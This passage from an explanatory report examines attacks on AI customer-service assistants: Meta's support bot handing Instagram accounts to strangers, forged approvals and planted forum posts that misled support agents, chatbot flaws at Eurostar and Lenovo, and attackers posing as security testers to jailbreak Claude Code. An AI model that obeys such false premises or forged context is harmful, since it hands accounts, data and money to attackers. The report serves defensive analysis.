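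Fixing a jailbreak can be disruptive. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic suspended the model for all users after the US government imposed export controls on 12 June. Access returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in over 99% of cases, a new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that led to the controls. That is a strong result against a known technique, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a new one.

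The fix also inconveniences legitimate users, because Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless cybersecurity requests to be surer of catching dangerous ones. It set a wider safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic also uses access controls and offline monitoring, and it invites outside researchers to report jailbreaks. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, because the industry doesn't have a consistent one.

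A small shop may have few of these defences. Its chatbot may serve anonymous visitors, which makes bans easy to evade, and the shop may have nobody to read the logs or investigate suspicious conversations. The shop also depends on the plugin's developer for patches, and most of the developers that Kaya and colleagues contacted about forged messages hadn't fixed the problem. The model's provider may see only the shop's account, not its visitors.

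Providers also focus on different dangers. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 don't cover ordinary fraud, and the company doesn't try to stop users from extracting Claude's system prompt.

But a refund normally requires an order, which gives a shop an advantage over a general chatbot. If the assistant must match each refund request to a logged-in customer and a real purchase, opening 21 accounts becomes much more expensive. The shop can also limit each customer to one automatic refund and send the rest to an employee.

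### Evidence that would settle the question

A convincing test would give skilled attackers a private copy of a complete application and pay them for obtaining improper refunds as well as harmful text. Some would face only the filters, while others would also face rate limits, bans and staff who could patch the system during the test. Comparing the two groups would show how much protection these extra measures add. The attackers would need several weeks, because Anthropic's demonstration would have seemed secure if it had ended after five days.

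The testers should report the hours, accounts and money spent on each successful attack, and how long each weakness stayed open. They should also run ordinary customers' messages through the same defences to count how many customers are wrongly blocked. After each fix, new attackers should try to get around it, because replaying the original attack would only show that the operator had stopped a known prompt.

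As with the GOV.UK Chat pilots, the number of independent attackers would matter more than the number of messages. No published test of a customer-service application comes close to this design. The nearest evidence is from the largest AI companies' own products and concerns weapons, a topic on which their defences are probably much stronger than a shop's.

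## What incidents in live customer service show

Without such a test, the best evidence on how people attack real support systems for gain comes from publicly known attacks. The best-documented case is a wave of account takeovers at Meta in the spring of 2026. The attackers mostly just asked for what they wanted, and nobody has reported that they needed a persona or an emotional appeal.

### How strangers took over Instagram accounts

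Meta launched an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems from start to finish, and said it could reset passwords and update profile settings. Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in, starting with selected cases in the US and Canada. These customers are the hardest to serve safely because they can't prove who they are by logging in.

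Attackers posed as the owners of other people's Instagram accounts and asked Meta's AI support bot to use the attackers' email address. They falsely claimed to be locked out, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026). Whoever received the reset link could set a new password and keep the owner out.

The method became public on the last weekend of May. According to Krebs on Security (2026), instructions spread on Telegram on 31 May, and intruders defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official with pro-Iranian images. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported the story first and also named the retailer Sephora as a victim. Meta confirmed to reporters that someone had hacked the Obama White House account but denied that they had used this method, according to The Next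 Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

The commonly cited figure of 20,225 hijacked accounts comes from Meta's notice to Maine's attorney general, published in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Meta dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and counts 30 victims in Maine. In a letter to Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta says it counted accounts that lacked two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), had their password reset through the tool, and had probably been entered by an intruder. Meta calls the count an upper bound because some of the people who got in may have been the real owners.

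Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, cite internal documents that give a larger number, about 34,000 affected accounts. Intruders breached 20,000 of them and took over the usernames of more than 3,500. The other 14,000 may be accounts for which an attacker obtained a reset link but couldn't log in.

Many of the attackers probably wanted the usernames most, since collectors pay well for short ones. The hackers on Telegram claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total, but they were also advertising stolen names for sale, so they had a reason to exaggerate. The intruders could also have seen victims' private messages, phone numbers and dates of birth. Meta told regulators that it didn't know what information, if any, they had looked at.

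### Manipulation or a missing check

In its letter, Meta maintains that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in separate code kept the system from comparing the requested email address with the one on file. The system therefore sent the reset link to an unfamiliar address instead of rejecting it. A Meta spokesperson told Isaac and Tan that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

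Others describe the attack as manipulation. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, reports that hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to persuade. The programmer Willison (2026) argues instead that the attack hardly qualifies as prompt injection and that the mistake was letting a support bot hand over an account in one step.

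The accounts with two-factor authentication are the best evidence on this question. The hackers said their method failed on all of them, and in its letter Meta also treats two-factor authentication as having kept intruders out. Attackers could tell the assistant the same lie about accounts with or without this protection, so the outcome depended on a check that no story could influence. The missing email check would presumably have stopped even a more moving story in the same way, but in its absence a plain lie was enough.

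That supports Meta's explanation of the bug, but not the claim that the tool worked properly in any sense that matters to the victims. The explanation comes from a company lawyer's account to regulators, and outsiders can't inspect the code. Even if it is accurate, Meta had built a system in which one faulty check let a stranger take over an account. A chat window may also have made the bug easier to reach. A web form that only offers to send a link to the address on file gives an attacker nowhere to enter another one, whereas an attacker can type any request into a chatbot.

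Making the model more suspicious would have been a poor fix, because people who really have lost access to an old email address ask for the same thing as attackers, in much the same words. Refusing all such requests would fail the users the assistant was meant to help. Meta told Isaac and Tan that, thanks to its automated agents, 30% more people in the US and Canada recovered hacked accounts last year.

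The attackers used a false premise, much as the camping shop customer did when she lied about her delivery date. They didn't need the model to disregard its developer's instructions or break its provider's rules.

Monitoring also failed, even though Meta's launch announcement had described another AI system that stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits. The Instagram takeovers continued for about six weeks, and Meta discovered them on the day the instructions spread on Telegram. At a steady pace, the attackers would have taken over about 460 accounts a day, few enough to go unnoticed among the genuine resets on a service as large as Instagram.

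Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) contrasts the episode with Meta's promise in March that it was rigorously testing its AI systems. The comparison is slightly unfair because that promise came in a passage mostly about content moderation. But a basic test of account recovery would include asking the system to send a link to the wrong address. Either nobody at Meta ran that test on the live system, or nobody acted on the result.

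Meta says it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it found the problem. Two days later, more users reported losing their accounts, and people on Telegram claimed that the method still worked. The Next Web treats this as a sign that the attacks had continued, although some owners may have only just noticed an earlier theft. Meta kept its other AI support products running but, according to the internal documents, paused one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password.

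### Flaws that researchers found first

In most of the other public cases, a researcher broke the support system and reported the flaw. These cases show what an attacker could have done, but the harm is harder to judge.

Ross Donald of Pen Test Partners used context manipulation on Eurostar's chatbot by altering earlier messages in the conversation, which the server failed to check. Donald's report, which Willing quotes, lists four weaknesses. Donald could also make the chatbot's replies run code in his own browser, and the server accepted made-up IDs for conversations and messages. Together, the last two flaws might have let an attacker plant code in another customer's chat, but Donald didn't test this.

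Nobody has reported any loss to a customer, and the chatbot had no private data to expose. Pen Test Partners and Eurostar disagree more about how Eurostar handled the warning. According to City AM, Pen Test Partners wrote to Eurostar on 11 June 2025 and again a week later, but got no answer. When a colleague of Donald's contacted Eurostar through LinkedIn, the company at first had no record of the report because it had outsourced its reporting system in the meantime. At one point Eurostar suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Eurostar maintains that it fixed the problems promptly.

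The flaw in Lenovo's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, was again in ordinary web software, but it could have done more damage. According to the OECD's monitor, an attacker could have combined prompt injection with the faulty display of replies to steal session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to a website. That might have given the attacker access to Lenovo's own systems.

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, failed in a less dangerous way. Users have got past the layer that limits it to shopping and had it write code and answer unrelated questions. Kaya and colleagues tested this kind of hijacking on their simulated shop. It uses Amazon's computing time and may embarrass the company, but it does not give away anyone's order or money.

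Willing mentions security testers who got a live consumer chatbot, Snapchat's My AI, to share harmful content by presenting their requests as storytelling, the most successful technique in Unit 42's tests. But My AI is a companion for general conversation, and the testers wanted forbidden text, so the case is closer to the jailbreak research than to a dispute over a refund.

### Support agents that trusted the wrong sender

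The widest set of findings on support agents comes from Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of Intigriti, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting security flaws). De Ceukelaire presented them in August 2026 at DEF CON 34, a hacking conference. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) report in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that this work earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends.

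In many of the attacks, the attacker impersonated a customer. Some agents accepted instructions by email without properly verifying the sender, so an outsider could read a customer's bills or change their personal details, depending on the agent's tools. In other cases there was an identity check, but attackers could evade it, for example because the chat and the telephone line counted failed attempts separately. As at Meta, the weakness was in how the application identified the user, and the model could not correct it.

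De Ceukelaire also forged context. In one example, a message contained what looked like an earlier approval from the company's staff, and the agent treated it as permission for a $4,200 refund. The model may have applied its rules correctly to a false record, as with the forged histories that Kaya and colleagues found in website plugins. Another attack didn't require talking to the agent. A comment on a company's public forum mentioned a nonexistent discount code, and the support agent later cited it as company policy.

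Even when employees must approve refunds, an attacker can sometimes send a message that a person and an agent read differently, so the employee approves something that looks harmless while the agent acts on hidden instructions. Human approval still helps if the employee checks the exact payment the software is about to make against the order, but it helps much less if the employee reads only the customer's message and the agent's summary.

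The bounties lend the findings some credibility, because companies rarely pay for flaws they don't believe are real. But most of the companies are anonymous, and the article mixes documented cases with illustrations, so readers can't always tell whether an agent actually paid the money. The article also doesn't report how many systems withstood the attacks, so readers can't tell how common the flaws are. De Ceukelaire could have had a few profitable weekends if half of all support agents had such flaws, or if only one in fifty did and he chose his targets well. Intigriti also earns money when companies pay for security testing.

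### The McDonald's and Chipotle claims

Some famous failures may never have happened. Viral posts claimed that users had hijacked McDonald's and Chipotle's support chatbots, but the companies or sources close to them said the claims were fabricated. This casts some doubt on the Chipotle project that Hou and colleagues cite as a real case of hijacking, although working software would be harder to fake than a screenshot.

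A company has good reason to deny that its chatbot misbehaved, so a denial doesn't settle whether it did. Trying the same prompt again may not settle it either, because a model can give a different reply each time and the operator may have changed the system since. The operator's logs would be much better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. The Meta takeovers are better documented. The evidence includes notices to two states, internal documents and named victims, and Meta accepts that the takeovers happened.

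The fake cases were also easier to invent than the real ones would have been. A burger chain's chatbot writing code is a good joke, and there is no victim who might contradict the story. Someone inventing a mass account takeover would have to produce thousands of people who had lost their accounts.

### Intruders who posed as security testers

Attackers did use personas in one of the most serious incidents on record, but the target was a general assistant. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attacks succeeded in a few cases. The attackers posed as employees of a legitimate security firm and told Claude it was running defensive tests. They also split the work into small tasks that looked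 harmless on their own.

This was a jailbreak, since Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with such attacks. The role gave Claude a believable reason to comply, because security firms do break into their clients' systems with permission. Unlike DAN, it didn't require Claude to drop its rules. The role was as much a false premise as a persona, and it resembles the tailored cover stories that worked best on Hashemi Rad and colleagues' retail agents.

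Anthropic's monitoring eventually caught the campaign, and the company banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations. The case shows that a plausible role can get a commercial model to take part in real crimes. How much the role contributed is unknown, because the attackers also split up the tasks and nobody ran the same campaign without the role. The case is also weak evidence about shops' AI assistants, which normally have no tools for breaking into a network.

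### Why incidents can't give a success rate

News reports almost never include the number of failed attempts, which is needed to calculate a success rate. GOV.UK Chat's count of blocked jailbreaks is a rare exception. For Meta, even the number of targets is uncertain. Attackers breached about 60% of the accounts they tried if they targeted only the 34,000 in the internal documents, but about 6% if they targeted ten times as many. Either rate would depend heavily on how many of the targets had two-factor authentication, so it would be a poor measure of how easily the assistant could be manipulated.

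Publicized incidents also give a distorted picture of which techniques are common. Suppose customers get 1,000 improper refunds by lying, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming public, while ten people get a chatbot to say something outrageous, each with a 50% chance of going viral. On average, the public would hear about one refund and five outrageous replies, even though the refunds were 100 times as common.

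Refund fraud is especially likely to stay hidden. The customer has no reason to report it, and the shop may record the payment as an ordinary return. A shop that pays one dishonest customer £400 also normally has nobody outside the company to notify, whereas Meta notified state authorities because the intruders may have reached people's personal data. The Meta takeovers might also have stayed hidden for longer if the attackers had kept to obscure accounts and hadn't published their method.

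Security researchers introduce a different bias because they look for flaws that a company will pay for or that make a good conference talk. They are therefore more likely to look for ways into other people's accounts than to test whether a sad story gets them a £10 voucher. Emotional appeals are nearly absent from these cases, but this is weak evidence that they fail. Researchers' warnings can also get lost, as the one sent to Eurostar did, and Donald wondered how many others had been.

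The cases are more useful for showing that a failure is possible and what it can cost. One confirmed takeover proves that a large company can release a support assistant with a fault this basic. To estimate its total losses, a company also needs to know how many people try and how often they succeed. The camping shop loses £400 on each improper refund. If 100 people a month try to get one and between 0.1% and 10% of them succeed, the shop loses between £40 and £4,000 a month on average. News stories can't narrow that range, but the shop could by checking a random sample of its paid refunds against the delivery records, which would also turn up some of the lies that nobody reported.
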